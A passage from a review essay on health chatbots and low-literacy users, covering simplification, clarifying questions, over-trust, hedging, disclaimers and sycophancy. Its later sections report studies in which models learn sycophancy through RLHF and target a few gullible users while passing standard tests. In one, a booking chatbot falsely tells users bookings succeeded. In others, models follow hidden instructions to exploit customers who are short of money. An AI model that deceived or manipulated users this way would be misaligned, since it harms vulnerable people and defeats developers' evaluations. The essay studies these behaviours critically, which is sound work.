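Developers could have a model simplify its answers. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers understand simplified text better. In the experiment, 4,563 people received short texts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Some read the original, some read a version simplified by Google's Gemini, and some had both. Everyone then answered five-option multiple-choice questions.

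The researchers designed the system to simplify without losing information. While they were refining its instructions, a second model split each original text into separate claims and looked for each one in the rewrite. It gave penalty points for missing claims and lost detail, and the most for untrue statements. A third model scored how readable the rewrite was. The researchers considered Flesch-Kincaid too crude for this because they had found that changes in its score were only loosely related to whether people found the text easier.

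Simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). For biomedical research articles, the gain was 14.6 points. The overall gain was still about four points when people could not look back at the text. This is encouraging for health advice, which patients often have to act on from memory.

Plain-language rewriting helps, but people still got more than half of the questions wrong with the simplified texts. The gain on biomedical texts may also be larger than an assistant's users would see, because research articles are harder to read than most chatbot replies and so have more room for improvement.

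Simplified text also made people more confident. Confidence rose significantly even for biology and for literature and philosophy, where Guidroz and colleagues do not report a gain in correct answers. A reader who finds a text easy may assume they have understood it, and a plain but wrong answer could be more persuasive for the same reason.

The experiment provides little direct evidence about low literacy. Guidroz and colleagues asked people about their education and how confident they were at understanding complex written English, but did not test their reading. They excluded anyone who did not use English as a main language. They also kept the texts short because, in a pilot study, long texts seemed to make people search the text rather than try to understand it. Real chatbot replies are often long, and adults at Level 1 find it difficult to search for a fact.

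Experiments on readers with known difficulties have been far smaller. Guidroz and colleagues cite German work with 18 people with intellectual disabilities and a Spanish study of 23 people with dyslexia, each with a comparison group of the same size. Such studies can show whether a rewrite helps people with those conditions, but most adults with low literacy have neither. A direct test would first measure participants' health literacy, randomly assign them original or simplified chatbot answers, and ask what they would do, preferably without making them write it down.

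### Questions before answers

A reply to a vague message has to cover several possibilities. *CARE-Bench* describes answers that combine self-care advice, emergency warnings and suggestions to see a doctor, so the reader has to work out which part applies. If the assistant asked a few targeted questions first, it could make a single recommendation. That would help with both problems in the Oxford trial, which were missing facts and users having to choose among suggestions.

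*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google with people who had health questions of their own. In the first, eight out of ten participants preferred an assistant that asked questions for at least four turns before answering over one that answered immediately. All ten answered its questions. One participant said they normally had trouble working out how much information to give.

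In the next study, the assistant put its questions inside or after long answers, and only one of ten people answered any of them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical, meant only to be thought about. These results are from small groups, but they suggest that newer models' follow-up questions may achieve little if they come at the end of a long reply, which slow readers are even less likely to finish.

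The researchers then moved the answer to a separate column, so that the main conversation contained only questions. In a blinded study, 130 people tried this version and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash in random order. The ordinary model's first replies contained no question in 90% of cases, while the new version's contained a specific question in 88%. People found the new version more helpful and better tailored to their situation. Their conversations about the cause of a symptom also lasted about five turns instead of three. Yet when people compared the two directly, they were neutral about which was easier to use and which they would choose next time.

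Sayres and colleagues measured satisfaction, not whether people reached the right conclusion. The participants were also comfortable with technology and paperwork. Of the 130, 61% had a degree, and the same share felt extremely confident filling out medical forms alone. Ayre and colleagues used the same question about forms in Australia to identify limited health literacy, so Sayres and colleagues could have broken down their results by literacy, but the main results don't include this.

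Asking more questions isn't always better, since each one takes effort to answer and gives the user another chance to give up. Song, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Ask or Answer*, trained models to weigh this cost when correcting false beliefs about health. A model asks another question only if

expected quality after asking − quality of answering now > cost per question × questions asked so far

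Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, each question adds a penalty of 0.02, and the model expects another question to improve its answer by 0.05. The model asks again after two questions, when the total penalty is 0.04, and answers after three, when the penalty reaches 0.06.

On the main set of false claims, with Llama 3.1 as the base model, this method scored 0.72 for quality, compared with 0.71 for a fixed series of questions and 0.57 for answering without asking. It used about 3.6 turns, while the fixed series used five. So most of the improvement came from asking questions at all, and the decision rule mainly reduced the number of turns. With Gemma as the base model, the method scored slightly higher for quality than the fixed series but made more factual errors.

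Song and colleagues report the largest gains for users with low literacy or strongly held false beliefs. But GPT-4o-mini simulated all the users and another language model scored the answers, and the Oxford trial gives good reason to doubt that simulated users predict what people will do. The rule also applies the same penalty for each question, whoever the user is. People with low literacy usually have more to gain from being asked, because they leave more out, but answering takes them more effort. An assistant would have to take both into account.

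A conversation led by the assistant can also make people more passive. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), 8 of 15 people looking for health information went along with the assistant's suggested next steps instead of asking what they wanted to know. They included a regular user and someone who had never used an assistant. An offer to explain more about a topic differs from a question about symptoms, and following a doctor's questions is usually sensible. But a user who simply accepts each suggestion may never mention the symptom that worried them.

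## Experiments on over-trust, hedging, warnings and explanations

To test whether people trust an assistant too much, researchers show them both right and wrong advice and compare how often they follow each. Someone who follows 90% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice is using the assistant well, while someone who follows 90% of both can't tell right advice from wrong.

A high trust rating alone does not show over-trust. If an assistant is right 95 times out of 100, a person who believes nearly everything it writes will make few mistakes. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly argues that whether doctors should give an AI recommendation more weight than their own assessment depends on how good the recommendation is and on their grounds for accepting it. Carol knows little medicine, so following a good assistant may be her best option, but she may follow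 it just as readily when it is wrong.

### Answers from doctors and from an early model

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four doctors judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers used these ratings to class 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. They then ran three experiments with about 100 people in each. The journal NEJM AI published the study in 2025.

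In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, no better than chance, and felt about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In the second, people rated answers without knowing the source. The ratings below are out of 5, except for validity, which is the share of people who judged the answer valid.

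| Answer | Understood it | Judged it valid | Trusted it | Would follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 4.58 | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.48 | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 3.97 | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The best test of over-trust is the comparison between accurate and low-accuracy AI answers. People rated the accurate answers slightly higher, but they were nearly as willing to follow the low-accuracy ones, which they trusted about as much as the doctors' answers.

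But "low accuracy" was a loose category that included any answer with three maybes and a yes, so some of these answers were doubtful rather than wrong. The doctors who sorted the answers also knew they were marking an AI. When six other doctors rated the answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI and the HealthTap doctors, whereas doctors who knew the source rated the AI lower. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been more accurate than their label suggested, and the public's trust in them less misplaced.

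The doctors' answers were also a weak baseline. They were short forum replies, some with typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand. Participants could have preferred the AI's answers partly because the writing was tidier.

In the third experiment, the researchers told people the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. People trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. Believing this did not raise their trust in low-accuracy answers, which suggests they noticed some difference in quality.

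### How explanations affect people without medical training

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Medicine in August 2026) tested over-trust more directly because every question had a known answer. The researchers recruited 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors. After a short lesson, the members of the public judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. They judged each photograph twice, once with an AI's verdict and once without. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

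One group saw only the verdict and a confidence score. The others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the verdict, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images. The table shows how the AI changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Shown with the verdict | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
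| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article by the lead author's university department, Xu describes the changes with written explanations as "about 13%" and "about 21%". This could mean either percentage points or relative changes, and the difference is considerable. If people were right 70% of the time by themselves, a fall of 21 points would take them to 49%, while a relative fall of 21% would take them to 55%. The paper's other figures show that these are points. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, a gain of 6.1 points, which is also the average of the last column. And since the AI was right about ten of the 12 photographs, the two figures for written explanations combine to give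 the overall gain in that row:

13.4 × (10 ÷ 12) − 21.1 × (2 ÷ 12) ≈ 7.7

Most of the harm came from the wrong verdict itself. People lost 14.6 points when they saw a wrong verdict with only a confidence score, and another 6.5 when they also saw a written explanation. That extra loss was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.035).

The AI still helped overall. If the effects stayed the same size, a verdict with a written explanation would raise people's accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 61% of the time. People averaged 76% accuracy but would have scored 83% by copying every verdict, so they relied too little on the right verdicts and too much on the wrong ones. Lowering their trust overall would have fixed only the second problem.

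Counting every mistake equally also makes the AI look more useful than it was, because a missed melanoma can kill, while a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary appointment. Accuracy on ordinary moles rose by about 11 points, which leaves a gain of only about one point on melanomas.

### Why the explanations were convincing

In this experiment, a separate image model made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for it, whether it was right or wrong. When the image model misclassified a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. A doctor could weigh that against the rest of the photograph, but someone who had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign would probably take it as confirmation. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people without medical training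 found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

The reasons a chat assistant gives for an answer may not be what led to it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* tested GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. When the researchers added a hint that pointed to a wrong option, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. In these cases, GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. The researchers also took steps from each explanation and blanked them out of the question one at a time, which changed the answer only about 10% of the time. This result is weaker evidence, since a sound answer based on several facts can still hold when one is removed. But a user who reads the reasons carefully before accepting an answer may be checking something that had little influence on it.

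### Whether expertise or literacy protects people

Wrong AI verdicts had almost no effect on the doctors' accuracy. But the doctors had the different and much harder task of naming the skin condition in each photograph. Without the AI, their first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time, so they could not have lost 21 points. A fairer comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task. The students were more likely to be right only when the AI was right, which suggests that experience does give some protection.

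Medical training is different from health literacy, though, and Xu and colleagues do not report results by health literacy or reading ability. They also excluded people who averaged more than five minutes per photograph, which may have removed some slow readers.

The closest Xu and colleagues came to identifying vulnerable users was to compare people who deferred to the AI with people who didn't. Those who deferred had been right 65.8% of the time without the AI, compared with 72.5% for the rest. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but their definition of deference partly guarantees the result. They counted people as deferential if their final answers were wrong on both of the photographs that the AI got wrong, which includes anyone who would have misjudged both anyway.

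People may also defer to the AI more when they see its verdict before making their own decision. Half of the participants decided first, and the other half saw the verdict first. Among the public, the share who deferred was 8.4 percentage points higher when the verdict came first, but this difference was not statistically significant. Among doctors who received written explanations, the share was 19 points higher. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

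Zewe suggests that having users give their own diagnosis first might be better. This makes sense for a doctor, who has something to compare with the AI's diagnosis. Carol would probably diagnose a pulled muscle, and committing to that would do little to help her recognise a clot.

### A study in which people noticed the errors

*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) found that people were much better at spotting bad advice. In the study, 115 adults, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, saw ten accurate and five inaccurate chatbot replies about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. They trusted the inaccurate replies about two points less than the accurate ones on a seven-point scale.

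This average hides large differences between the replies. Only 11% thought the inaccurate heartburn reply was accurate. It claimed that heartburn is never dangerous and advised the user to "just ignore it". But 36% believed the inaccurate headache reply, which blamed eye strain or dehydration and suggested rest and water. The heartburn reply was much easier to reject than Shekar and colleagues' low-accuracy answers, which were often doubtful rather than plainly wrong, or the explanations in the melanoma experiment, which used real medical criteria.

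The order of the replies made the task even easier. Everyone saw them in the same order and, judging by the numbering, the accurate reply to each complaint came just before the inaccurate one. Someone who has just read that chest pain could be a heart attack can more easily doubt a reassuring reply about it, but Carol would see only one reply. Denecke and Gabarron also decided which replies were accurate without checking with a clinician.

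People may also have rejected wrong advice because it surprised them. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) gave 1,502 American adults accurate advice that sometimes went against common sense, such as treating chest discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Participants found the surprising advice less credible than advice that matched their expectations, and the gap was larger for chest pain than for diet. If people judge advice by how well it fits what they already believe, they will catch an error such as "ignore your chest pain" but miss one that sounds like common sense, as "take a painkiller and rest" does for a sore leg.

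Denecke and Gabarron found no significant link between self-rated health literacy and trust (p = 0.226). This is very weak evidence about people with low literacy, because only six of the 115 participants rated themselves as lacking confidence with health information. The analysis also combined trust in all the replies, so it could not show whether people with low literacy are worse at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones, which is the important question. Someone who gave the ten accurate replies a 6 and the five inaccurate ones a 3 would average 5, the same as someone who gave every reply a 5. Detecting this difference would have required testing whether the gap in trust between accurate and inaccurate replies changed with literacy.

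### What a hedge has to tell the reader

Hedging is supposed to prevent over-trust by making readers more careful when an answer might be wrong. It only works if the reader knows what else the problem could be, how to recognise it and what to do about it. Carol would learn none of this from "This may be a muscle strain", but she would from "If the leg is swollen or warm, it could be a blood clot, so see a doctor today".

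Words such as "may" and "probably" seem to have little effect. Denecke and Gabarron asked people to rate how confident each reply sounded, from 1 to 7. Accurate replies averaged 5.4 when written to sound confident and 5.3 when written to sound tentative. Inaccurate replies averaged about 4 either way. People may have been rating how much they believed a reply more than how it was worded. Some commented that "probably" and "maybe" made them less sure of the advice, but two language models summarised these comments and nobody checked the summaries.

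The researchers also did not check whether the replies labelled tentative were really tentative. The inaccurate headache reply counted as tentative because it began "It's probably just eye strain", which most readers would find reassuring. A hedge on a harmless explanation can reassure people more than it warns them, because it names no other explanation.

A percentage is more exact, but the reader has to know how to act on it. If an assistant told Carol that she had a 5% chance of a clot, she might reasonably feel relieved, while a doctor would probably want to rule it out. Adults with low numeracy would find it even harder to know how to respond. In the melanoma experiment, the group that saw a confidence score with each verdict still lost 14.6 points when the AI was wrong, so the score alone was not enough to protect them.

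Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, note that experts in risk communication recommend natural frequencies, such as "5 in 100 people with these symptoms", which are easier to picture than percentages. But the experts developed this advice for measured risks, such as the side effects of a drug. Nobody has reliably measured how often a chatbot's answer to a given question leads to harm.

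"See a doctor" is the hardest phrase to interpret because assistants use it both to mean that the problem needs a doctor and as a formality they would add to any answer about a health problem. A nurse can usually tell which is meant from the rest of the answer, but Carol can't. A deadline helps, because "see a doctor today" is unlikely to be a formality.

### Disclaimers on every answer

If an assistant adds the same warning to every answer, the warning can't help anyone decide which answers to doubt. If 10 of every 100 answers are wrong and all 100 carry the warning, an answer with the warning still has a 10% chance of being wrong.

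Now suppose the assistant warns only when it is unsure, and that this puts a warning on eight of the ten wrong answers and nine of the 90 right ones. The chance that an answer with a warning is wrong is

8 ÷ (8 + 9) = 47%

and the chance that an answer without one is wrong is

2 ÷ (2 + 81) = 2.4%

The reader now has a good reason to check 17 answers and rely on the other 83. This works only if the assistant is more likely to be unsure when it is wrong. If it put a warning on nine right answers and one wrong one, 10% of the answers with a warning would again be wrong, and readers might trust the other nine wrong answers.

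ChatGPT and Gemini both show a permanent notice such as "AI can make mistakes" under the conversation. New users can learn from it that errors happen, but the notice is the same whether they ask about a recipe or a swollen leg.

It is less clear how often models still add medical disclaimers to the answers themselves. Denecke and Gabarron cite publications that found disclaimers in about 70% to 100% of chatbot responses, and other recent work showing that many commercial chatbots have dropped them. These findings may differ because they cover different models, dates or kinds of question. The rate also depends on whether researchers count "see a doctor if it gets worse" as a disclaimer or as part of the advice. In the MIRA tests, which covered only low-risk questions, newer models gave hardly any unnecessary disclaimers. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou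 whose title refers to "declining medical safety messaging".

It is uncertain how much protection users have lost as a result. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, between 50% and 89% of people, depending on the reply, would have sought a second opinion after a reply with a disclaimer, compared with about 41% to 88% after one without. Among replies with a disclaimer, the figure was highest for the heartburn reply, which most people already thought was wrong, and lowest for the rash reply, which gave accurate advice. People seem to have responded mainly to the medical complaint and the advice. The wording of the disclaimers also varied, so a clear and specific one might work better.

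### Explaining the risks before people ask

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a fuller warning works better. They recruited 500 American adults through Prolific, and 116 of them saw only a standing notice that AI can make mistakes. The others first read a series of cards. Each card described one risk of language models, gave an example health conversation and explained what was wrong with the reply. The risks were general for some people and specific to health for others. Some people also read about how the models work, for instance that they generate text by probability.

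Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations and answered questions about AI. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 among people who saw only the notice and 2.73 among those who saw the cards. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones. Explaining how the models work made no significant difference.

The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use AI for health. Confidence was 3.97 out of 5 with the notice and 3.85 with the cards, not a significant difference. In their written comments, many participants concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. People with low health literacy may not know how to do this. A few participants also misunderstood the examples, including one who took a privacy example to mean that an AI could retrieve a real person's medical records.

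Among people who saw only the notice, those who knew least about AI trusted it most and were the most confident about when to use it. The cards lowered their trust the most, bringing it closer to that of people who knew more. Zhou and colleagues see this as a correction of misplaced trust. They may be right, but they did not compare trust in correct and incorrect answers, so people could have become equally suspicious of both. They also measured knowledge of AI with just two questions, and someone can misunderstand how a language model works but still read well and know a lot about health.

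The cards shifted people's preference from AI towards ordinary web search for medical questions and for help with living with a condition. They made no significant difference for emotional companionship, where people preferred AI to search whether or not they had seen the cards.

Even where the cards worked, they would be hard to use in practice. People had to read several, waiting five seconds before they could respond to each, and the whole study took 24 minutes on average. Hardly anyone would do this before asking about a sore leg, and adults who struggle to read would probably be the most likely to skip it.

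### Teaching people which questions to ask

A short animation would be easier for most people to follow. The Sydney Health Literacy Lab tested one on a more suitable group, Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*). The researchers randomly assigned participants to watch the animation, look at images with a similar purpose, or see neither. Participants then rated how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT for help in several health situations. The analysis covered 592 people.

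For higher-risk situations, the average intention to use ChatGPT was 2.42 out of 5 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in the control group. For lower-risk situations, the groups did not differ (p = 0.800). People therefore became less willing to use ChatGPT only for the questions where a mistake would matter most, which is a more useful result than an overall fall in trust.

This approach is easier for users than judging each answer. Carol can't tell whether a reply about her leg is right, but she might learn that it is risky to rely on a chatbot for questions about new symptoms. She would still have to recognise her question as one of these, and a sore leg may not seem risky to her.

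The trial measured what people intended to do, and they may act differently late at night with a painful leg and no doctor available. It also did not show what they would do instead of asking ChatGPT. If they rang a nurse or went to a clinic, the animation would probably make them safer. But some people use chatbots because they can't afford a doctor or get an appointment. If they stopped asking and waited, they would lose any chance of the assistant mentioning a clot.

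## Sycophancy and users who cannot check the answer

Suppose Carol had written "think ive pulled a muscle in my leg what can i take". Her message now contains an opinion as well as a question. A sycophantic assistant would accept that she has pulled a muscle because she suggested it, even if it would have mentioned a clot to someone who only described the pain. Carol would probably like that reply because it agrees with her and recommends something she has in the cupboard. If the app asked for a rating, she might well give it a thumbs-up.

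### How ratings can teach a model to agree

In RLHF, a rater who knows that a swollen calf can mean a clot will prefer an answer that mentions that risk. Without that knowledge, a rater has to choose on other grounds, such as which answer is kinder or closer to what they already believed. If enough raters do this, the model trained to predict their ratings scores agreement higher, and training then makes the assistant agree more often.

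Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In an idealised version of RLHF, training changes the probability of each possible answer according to its predicted rating, or reward:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief 20% of the time before training, and agreeing answers earn one point more than correcting ones. With β = 1, the chance that it agrees becomes

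(0.2 × 2.72) ÷ (0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8) = 40%

and with β = 2 it becomes 65%. If correcting answers earned the extra point instead, agreement would fall to about 8% with β = 1. Training therefore strengthens whichever tendency the ratings favour. It has much less effect when the model is already sure of the facts. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to just under 3%.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour agreement or correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. When the researchers then had the system pick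 the highest-scoring of several answers, it agreed with the user more often on the first group of questions and less often on the second.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If they share the mistake, the bias should be worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it. Such a bias would matter a great deal in health, because a paid rater can look up the symptoms of a clot, while a user who presses thumbs-up usually has only their own knowledge.

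Paid raters can be misled too, especially when they are short of time, and an adult who reads slowly is short of time with almost any long answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people had limited time to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After the model went through RLHF, their false positive rate (how often they accepted wrong answers) rose by 24% on question answering and 18% on programming.

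### When a few users reward the wrong answer

Developers can also train a model on ratings from its users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too sycophantic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company attributed the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Ratings from users who can't check an answer can cause harm even if nearly all users rate sensibly. For example, 98% of users might give +1 to a true answer and −1 to a pleasing false one. The other 2%, who can't tell that the pleasing answer is false, might give it +1 and the true answer 0.

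| What the assistant does | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells everyone the truth | +1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Pleases everyone | −1 | +1 | −0.96 |
| Tells the 98% the truth and pleases the 2% | +1 | +1 | 1.00 |

If the model can tell the groups apart, training favours treating them differently, since this earns 1.00 and honesty towards everyone earns 0.98. The assistant would still give true answers to 98% of users, so its average honesty would look high. If the developer's test questions all sounded like they came from the larger group, the developer would find no false answers.

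But the model would need strong evidence about who it was talking to. If the probability that a user belongs to the smaller group is q, a pleasing answer earns 2q − 1 on average and a true one earns 1 − q, so the pleasing answer earns more only when q is above two thirds. Since only 2% of users belong to that group, a clue would have to be more than 98 times as common among them as among everyone else. Months of stored conversations might provide evidence that strong, but a few spelling mistakes would not come close.

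Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that models can learn this kind of targeting. They took Llama 3 8B, which its developer had already trained to be safe, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users while still giving the rest appropriate advice.

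With 2% of users open to manipulation, the trained model scored about the same on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training, so these standard tests did not detect the change. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the model's test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but not reliably.

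All the users in this study were simulated, and Williams and colleagues defined the 2% by gullibility or over-dependence on the chatbot, not by literacy. Fluent readers may also depend on a chatbot, and someone who reads poorly may be very suspicious of one. The study therefore shows that training on users' ratings can produce targeting, but not that any assistant targets people with low literacy. The results held even when the users' descriptions did not mention gullibility, so a model may be able to use other clues. Literacy could become such a clue only if people with low literacy rated answers differently from everyone else, which the study did not examine.

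Another of their simulations is closer to Carol's situation because none of the users could check the answer. The chatbot tried to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered these lies out of the training data, the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users didn't need to be gullible to reward the lie, because they, like Carol, could not see what the chatbot's confident reply left out.

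Later work has tested targeting by giving models hidden instructions instead of training them. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) told 15 models to act as a company's customer assistant and promote an option that they would not normally recommend. Customers mentioned a difficulty, such as being short of money, or stated the opposite. The researchers counted how often the assistant used what the customer had said as a reason to choose the company's option. Across nine openly available models, the instruction increased this rate by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who were short of money than for those who weren't, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones.

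Customers who wrote "I don't really understand how these things work" fared slightly better than those who claimed to know the subject in some detail, with an increase 3.4 points smaller. This offers some reassurance that admitting ignorance doesn't make exploitation more likely. But the customers had to say outright that they didn't understand, and many people with low health literacy don't realise what they don't understand. Jiang and colleagues also tested only single replies and did not measure whether real customers would follow them. Among the newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol hardly ever promoted the hidden goal, so developers can evidently train models to resist such instructions.

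### What happens to novices

Bo and colleagues tested how a sycophantic assistant affects people who know a little about a subject and hold some mistaken beliefs about it. They gave 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning two faulty programs to fix, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. Each program contained four planted errors, such as training data in which one category outnumbered the other ten to one. Every student used a more sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before each conversation, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong, so the chatbots had a stated opinion to agree with.

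The researchers measured how much each student closed the performance gap between the faulty program and a fully corrected version. On average, students closed 49% of the gap with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the more sycophantic one. The 5% figure was not significantly above zero. Results varied widely between students, but the difference between the chatbots was statistically significant (p = 0.003).

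The students asked both chatbots misconceived questions at similar rates and relied on both to a similar extent. But they spent about 47% of the task relying on unhelpful advice from the more sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% for the other. One student said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 24 students (71%) had not noticed that one chatbot agreed with them more, though five of the 17 had noticed something else, such as the formatting or the depth of the explanations. The students rated both chatbots as equally helpful and reliable. They did feel that the less sycophantic chatbot had offered more alternative ideas and that their program had improved more with it, but several attributed the difference to their own questions. Patients who are already embarrassed about not understanding their doctor may be especially likely to blame themselves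 in this way.

Sycophancy had much less effect on the beliefs of students who used chatbots often, which suggests that people with little digital experience could be more vulnerable. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from 24 people, 21 of whom used chatbots at least once a week. All were university students who were new to the task but presumably had no trouble reading the answers.

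The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of switching to an ordinary, less sycophantic assistant. A separate model, which had the list of planted errors, identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots. This gave the less sycophantic chatbot help that an ordinary assistant would lack, and the other chatbot was instructed to be sycophantic. Correction didn't always work. One student rejected a correct explanation from the less sycophantic chatbot and later rated that chatbot unreliable because it had disagreed.

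In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) found a similar problem with an unmodified model. They asked 557 adults to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three were even. Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence and saw a new sequence from GPT-5.1. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 will feel more certain, although the new sequence fits both that guess and the actual rule.

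When the chatbot presented random sequences of even numbers regardless of the guess, 29.5% of participants found the rule. Only 5.9% did with GPT-5.1's default behaviour, which involved no instruction to agree. This was about as low as the 8.4% among people whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses, and the default behaviour inflated confidence by a comparable amount. Although random sequences are not a realistic alternative to a helpful assistant, and more people in that group dropped out before their final confidence rating, the gap is large.

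Batista and Griffiths also showed mathematically that this can happen to a perfectly rational person, provided they don't know that the examples were chosen to fit their guess. Suppose Carol thinks the odds are 7 to 3 that she has pulled a muscle and not something worse. The assistant takes up her suggestion and mentions three facts, each of which is twice as likely with a strain as with a clot. If she assumes that it would have mentioned anything important, she should double the odds three times:

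7 : 3 → 14 : 3 → 28 : 3 → 56 : 3

She is now 95% sure, and every step of her reasoning was sound. All three facts could also be true, so checking each one would not help her. Ruth would be less likely to be misled because she knows about clots and would notice that the reply never mentioned them.

### Why agreeable answers get good ratings

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that people often prefer sycophantic AI. This preference makes sycophancy harder for developers to correct. The researchers first compared how 11 models and human advisers responded to people's accounts of their own behaviour. The models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. This seems to mean about 50 percentage points, because the human rate on general advice questions was 39% and the researchers report each model's difference from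 that figure. In 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about an invented conflict and an AI's response to it. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. After these conversations, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated their own behaviour about one point more justified on a seven-point scale and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

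In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality, were 13% more willing to use the sycophantic model again, and trusted its competence 6% to 8% more. Participants called the two chatbots objective or fair about equally often, so many seem to have mistaken agreement for an impartial opinion. The version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 reports a 49% gap between models and people and adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

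Part of this preference may be a dislike of harsh criticism. In the live experiment, the comparison chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Many people would rate such a chatbot poorly even if they didn't particularly want agreement.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by including an assistant told to value accuracy over agreement but remain respectful. It compares this assistant with two sycophantic versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and a version with no special instructions. A simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. The accuracy-focused assistant still gave the right answer at the end 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic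 version.

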